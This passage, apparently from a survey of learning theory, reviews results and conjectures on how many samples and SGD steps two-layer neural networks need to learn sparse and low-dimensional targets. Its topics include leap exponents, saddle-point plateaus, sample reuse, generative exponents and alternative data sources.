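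Such results need some condition that excludes networks built to carry out algorithms like Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir use the gradient condition number. For a network of width m, it is based on the gradient with respect to the m values w_j·x, and compares the largest possible squared norm of this gradient with its smallest mean square in any direction. If the condition number stays bounded as d grows, rare samples cannot dominate training, as their comparison of SGD with a random walk requires. They showed that it stays bounded for two-layer ReLU and sigmoid networks trained with the correlation loss. In the specially built networks, the gradients of some neurons vanish and the condition number becomes infinite. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether this happens only in contrived networks. If it does, a bounded condition number would give a precise meaning to the "regular"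 models for which Joshi and colleagues expect their predictions to hold.

These theorems test only part of the comparison. Gradients of the correlation loss are correlation queries, so the theorems cannot show whether the absolute loss keeps its advantage on targets like B in a rigorous analysis of ordinary SGD. Related work also relies on artificial noise. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) lists ordinary SGD without injected noise as a natural next question.

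### Free queries and a single training path

For the staircase A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and the absolute loss, a query learner can set the prediction to 3 and detect all four relevant inputs separately. A network whose output starts at zero receives the sign of A instead. The sign has a coefficient of ⅜ on z₁, zero on each of the other three single inputs, and ⅜, −⅛ and −⅛ on the products z₁z₂, z₁z₃ and z₁z₄. The network therefore has to learn z₁ before the weights on the other three inputs can grow. This extra stage takes bounded time, so the number of samples remains proportional to d.

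For a leap of 2, counting queries is not enough to predict what happens under linear scaling. The lower bound requires q/τ² to be at least of order d². SGD with a constant number of neurons computes order d² gradient entries in order d steps, so the bound does not rule out success. The network fails in the limit because of its particular training path, in which the weights on the missing inputs start at zero and stay there.

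Both theorems by Joshi and colleagues concern networks close to the mean-field limit. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, studied two-layer ReLU networks of finite width outside that regime. They shifted the averages of the ±1 inputs by random amounts, which with high probability gives every relevant input its own correlation with the label and reduces the leap to 1. SGD can then learn any sparse target, so a leap of 1 suffices in this setting too. The number of samples needed is less clear, because their theorem gives d² but they describe it elsewhere in the paper as linear.

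## What happens to targets with a leap above one?

With the squared loss, online SGD can learn targets of leap 2 and above, but it needs more training than linear scaling allows. The dimension-free dynamics get stuck at a saddle point of the loss, where the weights on the missing inputs are exactly zero, although moving several of these weights together would lower the loss. In a finite network, these weights start at random values of size about 1/√d, which training can amplify until the network escapes the saddle point.

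### How long the escape takes

Suppose the target is the product z₁⋯z_k. While the network's output is still small, the average pull on a neuron's weight u₁ is roughly

a × (k-th derivative of σ) × u₂u₃⋯u_k,

with the derivative averaged over the neuron's inputs. If each weight is about 1/√d, the pull is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). The pull on an irrelevant weight v_i is proportional to u₁⋯u_k v_i, which is smaller by a factor of about d. The signal therefore favours the right inputs, but it is weak. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, it is about 0.0001.

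In 2023, Abbe and colleagues estimated the training time by pretending that all k relevant weights of a neuron share one value α. In about half of the neurons, the signs of a and of the starting weights are such that the pull increases α. Apart from constants, α then obeys

dα/dt = α^(k−1), starting from α = 1/√d.

For k = 2 the growth is exponential, and α reaches order 1 after a time of order log d. For k ≥ 3 the solution is

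α(t) = (d^((k−2)/2) − (k−2)t)^(−1/(k−2)),

so α reaches order 1 at a time of order d^(k/2−1). With k = 3 and d = 10,000, this is α = 1/(100 − t). The weight has only doubled by t = 50, is 0.1 at t = 90 and reaches 1 at t = 99. This explains why the test error stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly.

To convert this time into a number of steps, we need to know how large η can be. Each update also moves a weight by a random amount of order η, and over T steps these movements add up to about η√T. They must stay below the initial overlap 1/√d, while the total drift time ηT has to reach d^(k/2−1). Dividing the second condition by the first gives √T ≈ d^((k−1)/2), hence

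T ≈ d^(k−1) and η ≈ d^(−k/2).

For d = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimates are:

| Inputs in the product | Initial pull | Rescaled time t | Step size η | Steps T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² |

Counting samples also gives the number of steps. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so detecting a signal of size d^(−(k−1)/2) takes about d^(k−1) samples.

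Larger steps would not speed this up. Barzilai and Shamir explain why with a single neuron. After T steps, its weight vector is its starting value plus a sum of T input vectors with random-looking coefficients. The length of that sum grows like √(Td), but its component along any fixed direction grows only like √T. Larger steps make the whole vector longer, but the fraction of it that points along the relevant inputs stays near 1/√d.

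### The leap conjecture

A target with several monomials can have several saddles. Once the network has found some of the relevant inputs, the next monomial only requires it to find the new ones, and the plateau with the most new inputs takes up most of the training. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that online SGD with the squared loss therefore needs about

d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) steps,

up to logarithms and a power of 1/ε, where ε is the desired test error. They conjectured that this number is both sufficient and necessary. Each step updates d weights per neuron, so a network of constant size needs about d^(max(leap, 2)) operations.

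The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth, with size polynomial in d and a rotationally symmetric distribution of initial weights. The inputs can be ±1 or Gaussian. Like the theorem for leap 1, it excludes a set of coefficients with zero volume. One excluded target is the symmetric z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃. Abbe and colleagues expect SGD to break its symmetry after about d(log d)ᶜ steps, for some constant c.

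For Gaussian inputs, the leap also counts powers of an input. The target z₁³ − 3z₁ depends on one input but has leap 3, because it is uncorrelated with every polynomial in z₁ of degree 2 or less. If the leap depends on the choice of perpendicular axes, the largest value is the one that matters.

According to the conjecture, adding an easier monomial to a target can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4 and needs about d³ steps. Adding z₁z₂ reduces the leap to 2 and the number of steps to about d. With d = 100, the number falls from a million to a hundred, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ samples in both cases.

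From leap 2 upwards, this amount of computation matches the number of correlation queries the idealised learner needs. For ±1 inputs and leap L, the learner needs on the order of d^L queries at a constant tolerance, and SGD takes d^(L−1) steps of d operations per neuron, which also gives d^L. SGD does extra work at leap 1 because it needs on the order of d samples to find any direction. From leap 2 upwards, the weak initial signal requires at least that many samples anyway.

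The match is less clear for Gaussian inputs, where Abbe and colleagues proved only a lower bound of d^(L/2) for correlation queries. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) describes an existing variant of online SGD that smooths the loss. Smoothed SGD needs about d^(k/2) samples to learn a target that depends on one direction and has information exponent k ≥ 2, where k is the degree of the lowest nonconstant term. This is the best possible for learners restricted to correlations. Plain online SGD needs about d^(k−1) samples, which is more when k > 2.

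### What the 2023 theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and a few families of targets. When the target is a product of k inputs, they showed that d^(k−1) times a power of log d training steps on the first layer are enough for the network to find the support. In the neurons with the right signs, the weights on the relevant inputs reach a fixed size, while the other weights stay near 1/√d.

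They also showed that little happens before the escape. If training stops earlier by a suitable power of log d, no first-layer weight has moved by more than a small fraction of its initial size. A network with at most about log d neurons then has an error of at least 1 − log(d)/d^k even with the best possible output weights, compared with an error of 1 for predicting zero.

The proof requires several changes to ordinary SGD:

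- The first layer trains before the output weights, which start out extremely small. The network's output is then negligible and the neurons do not affect one another.
- After each step, a projection limits the size of the first-layer weights. With the output weights frozen, the error does not shrink once the support is found, so nothing else would stop these weights from growing.
- The projection acts on individual coordinates, so the proof covers only targets that depend on a few coordinates, not on a few rotated directions.

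For targets with several monomials, the theorems apply when each monomial contains the previous one and adds at least two inputs, as in z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅. The total number of steps agrees with the conjecture, but the lengths of the shorter plateaus do not. The step size has to be small enough for the largest leap, which slows the earlier stages. If the largest leap is 4, a leap of 2 takes about d² steps instead of d. Changing the step size during training fixes this when the leaps increase, but the theorems do not establish the same sequence of plateaus when the leaps decrease.

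### A simulation with four plateaus

Abbe and colleagues also trained a network without these modifications on

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄,

with ±1 inputs and d = 100. It had 300 neurons with a shifted sigmoid activation, and both layers trained together with a constant step size of 0.4/d. The network learned the monomials one after another:

| Monomial | New inputs | Approximate steps | Value for d = 100 |
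|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁⋯z₅ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| z₁⋯z₉ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| z₁⋯z₁₄ | 5 | d⁴ | 100 million |

The test error drops each time the network learns a monomial and plateaus between drops. The third monomial takes about as long to learn as the second, although it contains nine inputs and the second contains five. The length of a plateau therefore depends on the number of new inputs, not on the degree of the monomial.

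The shorter plateaus had the length the conjecture predicts, even though the step size was constant. Abbe and colleagues suspect that training both layers together limits the noise, but could not analyse this. Since the simulation used a single value of d, it cannot establish the exponents by itself. In a separate experiment with five-layer networks and a target of leap 3, they varied d from 50 to 400, and the plateaus became more pronounced as d grew.

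### Products of two inputs

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved the rate for leap 2 without modifying SGD. Each of the d inputs is ±1, and the label is −z₁z₂, the exclusive or (XOR) of two of them. A ReLU network learns this label from d samples, up to a power of log d, whereas a kernel method needs on the order of d². Both layers train together on the logistic loss. Because the label takes only two values, the leap is also 2 for this loss.

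The theorem requires batches somewhat larger than d, and the number of neurons can range from a power of log d to a power of d. The number of steps is only a power of log d, because each step can be large when the batch averages out most of the noise.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the output is small and the neurons evolve almost independently. Neurons with positive output weights grow along (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the directions in the plane of the two relevant inputs where the label is +1, while those with negative output weights grow along (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This phase takes time of order log d, which is already too long for the dimension-free limit.

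In the second phase, the two layers reinforce each other. A neuron that has found the signal gets a larger output weight, which makes its first-layer weights grow faster. So only a small fraction of the neurons need to find the signal in the first phase. If only the first layer trained, the irrelevant parts of the weights could grow about as fast as the signal unless the four directions stayed carefully balanced. Training both layers makes the network's success more robust here, although the dynamics are harder to analyse.

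*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends this result to Gaussian inputs, where the label is minus the sign of z₁z₂. Many inputs then lie close to the boundary between the two classes, and neurons with the same preferred direction grow at different rates. The proof therefore tracks the average of each of the four groups of neurons rather than individual neurons.

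The sample size is again d times a power of log d, but the guaranteed upper bound on the loss falls only as 1/√(log log d). Ignoring constants, that is 0.67 for d = 10,000 and still 0.43 for d = 10¹⁰⁰. The guarantee is better for classification, because the network almost always correctly classifies inputs more than a fixed distance from the boundary.

### Products of more inputs

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that about d^(k−1) samples are enough for sign SGD to learn a product of k inputs of ±1. Sign SGD moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, or leaves the weight unchanged if the gradient is below a threshold. The network's activation is σ(s) = s^k, its output weights are fixed at ±1, and its first-layer weights start at ±1.

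Averaged over all inputs, the initial gradient has size k! on a relevant weight and is zero on an irrelevant one. The threshold is 0.1 × k!, so if the averages are accurate, training updates only the relevant weights. All weights also shrink by a fixed proportion at every step. In neurons with the right signs, the updates exactly offset this shrinkage, so the relevant weights keep their initial values. Every other weight decays towards zero. After order k log d steps, the remaining weights form a network that computes the product.

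The batches must be large. A neuron's initial weight vector has length √d, so w·x is typically of size √d, and the gradient on a single sample is of order d^((k−1)/2). Averaging over b samples divides this noise by √b, so b must be of order d^(k−1), up to logarithms, to bring the noise below the threshold. The number of neurons has to be exponential in k but need not grow with d.

Sign SGD treats each coordinate separately, so it is not rotationally symmetric, and Kou and colleagues note that it could perform worse if the data came in unknown, rotated coordinates. The activation also has to match the number of inputs in the product. Their theorem establishes the expected rate for ±1 inputs, but under conditions quite different from those in the conjecture.

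### The status of the conjecture

The conjecture appears to be open in general. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) compares SGD with regression trees on the condition that the conjecture is true, and results up to September 2026 settle only parts of it. The upper bounds that agree with it, up to powers of log d, each cover a narrow set of targets:

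| Target | Inputs | Samples | Neurons | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product of k inputs | Gaussian | d^(k−1) | constant | layers train separately, with projections |
| product of k inputs | ±1 | d^(k−1) | constant for fixed k | sign SGD, activation s^k |
| XOR | ±1 | d | power of log d or more | leap 2 only |
| sign of a product of two | Gaussian | d | power of d | very slow guarantee on the loss |

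More is known about the lower bound. In 2021, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that training a single neuron takes about d^(k−1) steps when the target has a known activation, one unknown direction and information exponent k ≥ 2. In 2026, Barzilai and Shamir proved that standard SGD needs at least about d^(max(k−1, 1)) samples for a broad class of networks, even when the target has several relevant directions. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples.

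The information exponent describes only the first saddle, so it can be smaller than the leap, which describes the worst one. For example, the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has information exponent 1 but leap 3. The new bound for it is of order d samples, while the conjectured number is about d². A full proof of the conjectured lower bound would have to show that the network cannot learn z₂, z₃ and z₄ sooner than that, even after it has learned z₁.

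Tsiolis and colleagues show that the conjectured lower bound depends on details of the update rule. In their variant, a gradient step first changes a neuron's output weight, and the first-layer update then uses the new value. The change in the output weight is proportional to the label y, and the first-layer update multiplies it by y again, which produces a term in y². Ordinary SGD computes both updates from the old weights, so this term does not appear in the same step.

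For the Gaussian target z₁³ − 3z₁, the square of the label y correlates with z₁² − 1, so y² has information exponent 2, while y has 3. With a suitable activation and a large enough step size for the output weights, the variant needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. With a small step size, the y² term is negligible and the number of samples needed returns to about d². This result does not refute the conjecture, since the variant is not ordinary SGD. The variant also would not help with products of ±1 inputs, because their labels always have y² = 1.

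### Training both layers together

Most proofs that a network learns a target in stages assume that its layers are trained one at a time or that its output is negligible at the start of training. Two papers from 2026 analyse networks whose layers or neurons interact from the start.

*Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) studies an infinitely wide network trained by gradient flow on the expected squared loss. The target is an unknown function of one direction in Gaussian input space. Both layers train at once, but the output weights move 1/ε times as fast as the first-layer weights, where ε is a small ratio of speeds, not an error. The system is called singularly perturbed because its behaviour changes qualitatively when ε is set to zero.

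They proved that the network learns the constant part of the target by a time of order ε log(1/ε), and the linear part by one of order √ε log(1/ε). These times match earlier, non-rigorous calculations by Berthier, Montanari and Zhou. For the quadratic part, Gerbelot and Mourrat analysed a simplified system that keeps only the first three components, and found a time of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, and with the other constants equal to 1, the three times are roughly 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1.

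The earlier calculations ignored the constant and linear parts once the network had learned them, but the new analysis shows that they cannot be ignored while the network learns the quadratic part. A small fraction of the neurons grows a lot to fit the quadratic part, while the rest rearrange to preserve what the network has already learned. The target has a nonzero linear part, so its leap is 1. The stages of learning come from the different speeds of the two layers, not from the input dimension, so learning in stages is not by itself evidence of a large leap.

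*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers Gaussian inputs and a target that is a sum of r neurons with perpendicular weight vectors and the same even activation as the network. The target's lowest nonconstant terms have degree 2 and together involve every relevant direction, so the leap is 2. The network starts with weight vectors of length about 1, so its initial output is not negligible. Each neuron's output weight is tied to the squared length of its weight vector. The network is trained by gradient flow on a fixed set of samples, with weight decay and a brief technical change to the neurons' speeds.

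The loss falls in three stages, at times that Zhou and colleagues determined up to logarithmic factors:

| Part of the target | Time | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 1/r | the total squared length of the weight vectors adjusts to the target's mean |
| degree 2 | 1 | weight moves from irrelevant directions into the r relevant ones |
| degree 4 and higher | r | weight concentrates on neurons aligned with a single target direction |

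After the first stage, the total squared length is nearly fixed, so some neurons or directions can grow only if others shrink. Analyses that start from a negligible output do not capture this competition, because in them each neuron grows independently of the others. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent with d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 samples, and observed the same stages.

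The theorem requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ samples, and r has to lie roughly between log² d and log³ d. The leap conjecture would predict only about d samples for online SGD with a fixed number of relevant directions. Zhou and colleagues do not regard their bounds as optimal. The large numbers come from the step that compares the finite network with an idealised one that has the same symmetries as the target.

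## Can other training procedures or other data make hard targets easier?

The leap depends on the loss and the data as well as on the target. For example, B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄ has leap 3 with the squared loss but leap 1 with the absolute loss. Reusing samples with the squared loss, as ordinary training does, has much the same effect.

### Using the same samples twice

Take a single neuron with a = 1 and w = 0, and ignore the network's output, which is small at the start. One squared-loss step on a sample (x, y) moves the weights to

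w¹ = ησ′(0) y x.

Now take a second step on the same sample. For ±1 inputs |x|² = d, so the neuron's weighted sum is w¹·x = cy, with c = ηdσ′(0). The second step therefore adds

η y σ′(cy) x.

The label now enters through T(y) = yσ′(cy), which expands to

T(y) = σ′(0) y + cσ″(0) y² + ½c²σ‴(0) y³ + …

If ηd is of order 1, the higher powers of y matter even with the squared loss. On a fresh sample x′, their effect would vanish for large d, because x·x′ is typically of size √d instead of d. This calculation comes from *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), where Lee, Oko and colleagues credit the idea to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* by Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024).

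For B, the average of y z₁ is zero. With a tanh neuron and c = ¼, the average of T(y) z₁ is about −0.18, and the same holds for the other three relevant inputs, so two steps are enough to distinguish all four from the irrelevant inputs. For C = z₁z₂z₃, the second step does not help because C's labels take only two values.

The average of T(y) x_i is a statistical query (SQ) but not a correlation statistical query (CSQ). Reusing samples therefore removes the squared loss's usual restriction to correlations, so CSQ lower bounds no longer apply. Dandi and colleagues expect SQ lower bounds to hold because the procedure still works with averages of functions of x and y. If they are right, the exponent can fall from the CSQ leap to the SQ leap but not below it.

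With a batch of n samples, each sample contributes about (ηd/n) y to its own weighted sum, and the other n − 1 samples add random noise. The ratio ηd/n must vanish in the mean-field limit with fresh samples, which is why the dimension-free dynamics do not show this effect. After the first step, the weights may have no component along the relevant inputs, and so cannot predict labels on new data, but they already contain information about the training labels. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress.

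Their theorem concerns Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on a few directions, fixed output weights and n = αd samples for any constant α > 0. Two gradient steps on the full batch give the first-layer weights a lasting overlap with every relevant direction v for which

E[F(y) (v·x)] ≠ 0 for some polynomial F.

If no relevant direction satisfies this condition for any analytic function F, then no fixed number of steps is enough to find any of them. The positive part requires a suitable step size and a smooth activation whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero. The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, but the heuristic argument does not, and the calculation for B above suggests that ±1 inputs behave the same way.

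In simulations with d = 5,000 and n = 15,000, a single ReLU neuron trained on z³ − 3z clearly overlapped with the target direction after two steps on the same batch. With a fresh batch at each step, it learned nothing. Both procedures failed on z⁴ − 6z² + 3 because that target and every function of it are even in z.

These results disprove a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing samples could lower the requirement for a target of leap L only to about d^(max(L/2, 1)). Their conjecture about online SGD is unaffected.

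The repetitions need not be consecutive. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) analyses an algorithm that processes each sample twice in a row, and reports a similar effect when standard SGD runs for several epochs. Dandi and colleagues add that real datasets contain many near-duplicates, so even a single pass over them may behave more like training with reuse. If they are right, the CSQ leap describes the rather special situation in which training never repeats a sample, even approximately.

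### How many samples per input dimension?

For training on a fixed dataset, one can try to find the constant in front of d as well as the exponent. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied full-batch gradient descent on the first layer of a network with a fixed number of neurons. They assumed Gaussian inputs and held n/d fixed as d grows.

A relevant direction is called hard if the input's coordinate along it still averages zero once the label and the target's other relevant coordinates are known. In y = z², for instance, z is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the label. In a constant number of steps, gradient descent finds the easy directions but stays nearly orthogonal to the hard ones, while partly overfitting the training data.

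The gradient then becomes small, and further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Moving along that eigenvector lowers the loss and brings the weights closer to the hard directions. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors overlaps with those directions.

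For y = z², a single neuron with a GELU activation and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones), the predicted threshold is n/d ≈ 6.0, and simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 agree. The best known spectral method, which takes the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, needs only n/d = 0.5. At d = 4,000, this means about 2,000 samples instead of 24,000. Montanari and Wang attribute the gap to the Hessian acting like a spectral method with a poorly chosen transformation of the labels. Gradient descent succeeded with about a fifth as many samples when it started from the optimal spectral estimate instead of a random point.

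The same explanation applies to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the neuron turned towards the target direction and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as n/d decreases towards the threshold, because the negative eigenvalue is barely separated from the other eigenvalues there.

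Montanari and Wang proved the transition in the Hessian after a constant number of steps. Their simulations support, but do not prove, the hypothesis that this transition determines what training does over the following log d or so steps. Query bounds cannot help with this question because 0.5d and 6d are both of order d.

### Information and generative exponents

When inputs x are Gaussian and the target depends only on their projection z onto an unknown direction, its difficulty depends on polynomial degrees instead of the number of input coordinates. The information exponent is the degree of the target's lowest nonconstant Hermite term. For learners that can transform the label y, the counterpart is the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation T(y) can achieve. The information exponent corresponds to the CSQ leap, and the generative exponent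 corresponds to the SQ leap.

For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 0 but the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the label reduces the exponent from 3 to 1. Every polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the polynomial is even. Some other functions stay hard under every transformation:

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Samples for online SGD | SQ lower bound on samples |
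|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z² e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The last column gives d^(max(k/2, 1)) for generative exponent k. It applies to learners that use polynomially many queries, with a tolerance of about 1/√n for n samples.

In 2024, Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches learns any polynomial of one input direction with order d samples and order d steps, up to powers of log d. Their procedure trains the layers separately and gives each neuron its own polynomial activation. They also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons to learn z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on one fixed batch reached a low test error with roughly order d samples, while online SGD produced no overlap with the target even with more than order d² samples.

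For generative exponent k, their theorem needs d^(max(k−1, 1)) samples, which exceeds the SQ bound when k is above 2. Chen, Wu and colleagues closed this gap in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?* (2025). The obstacle, as in online SGD, is that the initial signal is weak compared with the noise in the gradient.

Chen and colleagues compute the gradient at many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron and average the results. The perturbed weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so averaging cancels much of the noise but preserves the signal. This reduces the number of samples needed to d^(max(k/2, 1)), up to logarithms, in polynomial time. In simulations with z²e^(−z²) and d between 37 and 122, the number of samples needed for a given alignment grew roughly as d², as predicted. Choosing a suitable activation requires knowing the generative exponent. If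 the unknown direction has only s nonzero coordinates, with s well below √d, a modified perturbation reduces the number of samples to about s^k.

### Several unknown directions

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the generative exponent to targets with several relevant directions. Suppose a learner has already found a subspace S of them. It can now use any function T of the label and of the input's projection onto S. Let k(S) be the lowest degree of a polynomial q in the remaining relevant directions, with average zero, such that

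E[T(y, z_S) q] ≠ 0 for some T.

The learner adds the directions that become visible at this degree and repeats the step. The generative leap is the largest k(S) across these steps.

For the target y = z₁z₂z₃ with Gaussian inputs, the average of y²(z₁² − 1) is 2, and the same holds for z₂ and z₃. Because this average is nonzero and z₁² − 1 has degree 2, the generative leap is 2. The sign of z₁z₂z₃ is harder, with a generative leap of 3. It takes only two values, so transforming it doesn't help, and the lowest-degree polynomial it correlates with is z₁z₂z₃ itself.

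Damian and colleagues proved that d^(max(k/2, 1)) samples are enough to learn a target with generative leap k, and that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data need at least that many, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that matches this bound is a spectral method, not a neural network, and works without advance knowledge of the target. Polynomials of several directions again have a generative leap of at most 2, so order d samples are enough to learn any of them.

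*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can also learn a broad class of such polynomials with about d samples and d² running time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. No method can succeed with substantially fewer samples, because an unknown direction has d coordinates.

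Their proof shows that gradient descent carries out a well-known algorithm for finding eigenvectors. The activation has σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1, so σ′(w·x) ≈ w·x for small weights, and the gradient for a neuron is approximately a multiple of Mw, where

M = average of ℓ′(0, y) x xᵀ over the training data.

With large steps, training therefore repeatedly multiplies w by M, up to a constant. This is power iteration, which amplifies the directions in which M has large eigenvalues. With infinite data, only the relevant directions would have nonzero eigenvalues, but a finite sample adds smaller ones in every other direction.

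The result depends on when the first layer stops training. Suppose that two relevant directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8 and that the noise reaches 0.4. After ten multiplications, the relative sizes are 1, 0.11 and 0.0001, which suppresses the noise and keeps both relevant directions. After a hundred, the second relevant direction has shrunk to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and every neuron points along the first. Zhang and colleagues stop training the first layer after the noise is suppressed but before the weaker relevant directions are lost, and then train the output weights.

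The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires M to reveal all relevant directions at once, with positive eigenvalues. This excludes staircase targets, in which one direction becomes visible only after the learner has found another, even though this structure helps online SGD. They do not know whether their method extends to such targets. Whether a given target meets the condition also depends on the loss, because M depends on the label only through ℓ′(0, y). Their theorem covers all of training but does not determine the constants, whereas Montanari and Wang determine the constant for the first hard direction but do not follow training to the end.

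### Inputs from a random walk

None of these methods helps with products of ±1 inputs, but a different source of data can. Cornacchia and colleagues draw samples from a lazy random walk instead of independently. Each step picks one of the d inputs at random and flips it with probability ½. The label can change only when the flipped input is relevant, so an observer who notes which flips change the label of a product would identify the relevant inputs after about d log P steps.

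To let a network use this information, they train it with a temporal-difference loss,

½α(Δy − Δf)² + ½(1 − α)(y − f)²,

where Δy and Δf are the changes in the label and in the network's output from one sample to the next. The first layer starts at zero and takes a single large step with α = 1. The resulting weight on x_i is proportional to the sum of Δy Δx_i over the batch.

If x_i is irrelevant, every term in this sum is zero, because the label does not change when x_i flips, and Δx_i = 0 when x_i does not flip. If x_i is relevant and the target is C, each flip of x_i contributes 4 or −4. These contributions average to zero, so the expected gradient contains no signal. But a finite sum of random signs rarely cancels exactly. The noise that hides the support in ordinary training therefore appears here only on the relevant inputs, since the sums for irrelevant inputs are exactly zero. With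 a batch of 100d consecutive pairs, each relevant input flips about 50 times, and its sum typically has magnitude around 30.

All neurons end up with the same first-layer weights w. Because of the random sums, w·x likely takes a different value for each of the 2^P combinations of relevant inputs. Neurons with different random biases can then fit any function of those inputs, and a second phase trains the output weights on the squared loss.

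For fixed P, the theorem requires on the order of d samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any sparse target whose relevant inputs all have a non-negligible effect on the label. The number of neurons grows only as log d. But the constants can be very large. If the failure probability is of order ε, the bound on the second phase contains the factor ε^(−18), which is 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.1.

The result does not contradict the query bounds for C, because those bounds allow only averages of a function of one input and its label. Averaging a function of two consecutive samples is a more powerful query. Cornacchia and colleagues also proved that noisy gradient descent with large batches gains little from the walk if it uses an ordinary convex loss computed separately on each sample. The inputs visited over a long walk are uniformly distributed, so an average over a large batch is close to one over independent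 samples. The lower bound does not cover small batches, and in their experiments small-batch SGD with the squared loss sometimes seemed to benefit from the correlations.

### Biased inputs and augmented data

Inputs that favour one sign also make products easier. Suppose the inputs are still independent but each has average μ. For C,

E[y (z₁ − μ)] = μ²(1 − μ²),

which is 0.19 at μ = ½. The same holds for z₂ and z₃, while every irrelevant input gives zero, so the leap falls from 3 to 1. For a product of P inputs the correlation is μ^(P−1)(1 − μ²). At μ = ½ and P = 10 it is only 0.0015, and training would need correspondingly more data.

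The query theory still applies when the inputs are biased, but its answer changes because the detectable sets depend on the input distribution. The bias has to be somewhat irregular to work for every target. For example, at μ = ½, the target z₁z₂z₃ − ¼z₁ has no correlation with z₁ − μ, because the contributions of its two terms cancel. The 2025 theorem on biased inputs avoids such cancellations by drawing the biases at random.

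Once a network has learned the target on every combination of relevant inputs, it also predicts correctly on uniform inputs. Training on biased data can therefore improve performance on unbiased test data. Cornacchia and colleagues cite recent work on this effect, called positive distribution shift.

Other changes to the data do not change the exponent. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) considered Gaussian inputs and a target that sums the same function over r cyclic shifts of one unknown direction, where r grows like a power of d below √d. If the function has information exponent p ≥ 3, online SGD with the correlation loss needs about rd^(p−1) samples. Averaging each sample's gradient over all r shifted copies of the input reduces this to d^(p−1). For d = 10,000, r = 10 and p = 3, ignoring logarithms, that is 10⁸ samples instead of 10⁹. The averaging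 reduces gradient noise without changing the expected gradient, because the shifts do not change the target or the input distribution. SGD therefore still starts with the same weak signal.

### Adding noise to a very wide network

Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds a random motion to every neuron:

dθ = −∇ψ(θ; ρ_t) dt + √(2λ) dB.

B is Brownian motion and λ is called the temperature. In practice ψ also includes a penalty on large weights, which stops the neurons from drifting away. In the limit of infinite width, the continuity equation gains a diffusion term:

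∂_t ρ_t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇ψ) + λΔρ_t.

Diffusion carries neurons into every part of weight space, including gaps that the noiseless flow cannot cross. The equation is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

½R(ρ) + λ ∫ ρ log ρ,

plus the weight penalty. The second term is the negative entropy, which is large for concentrated distributions. The sum has a single minimiser, whose density is proportional to exp(−ψ/λ), so there are no bad stationary points to rule out.

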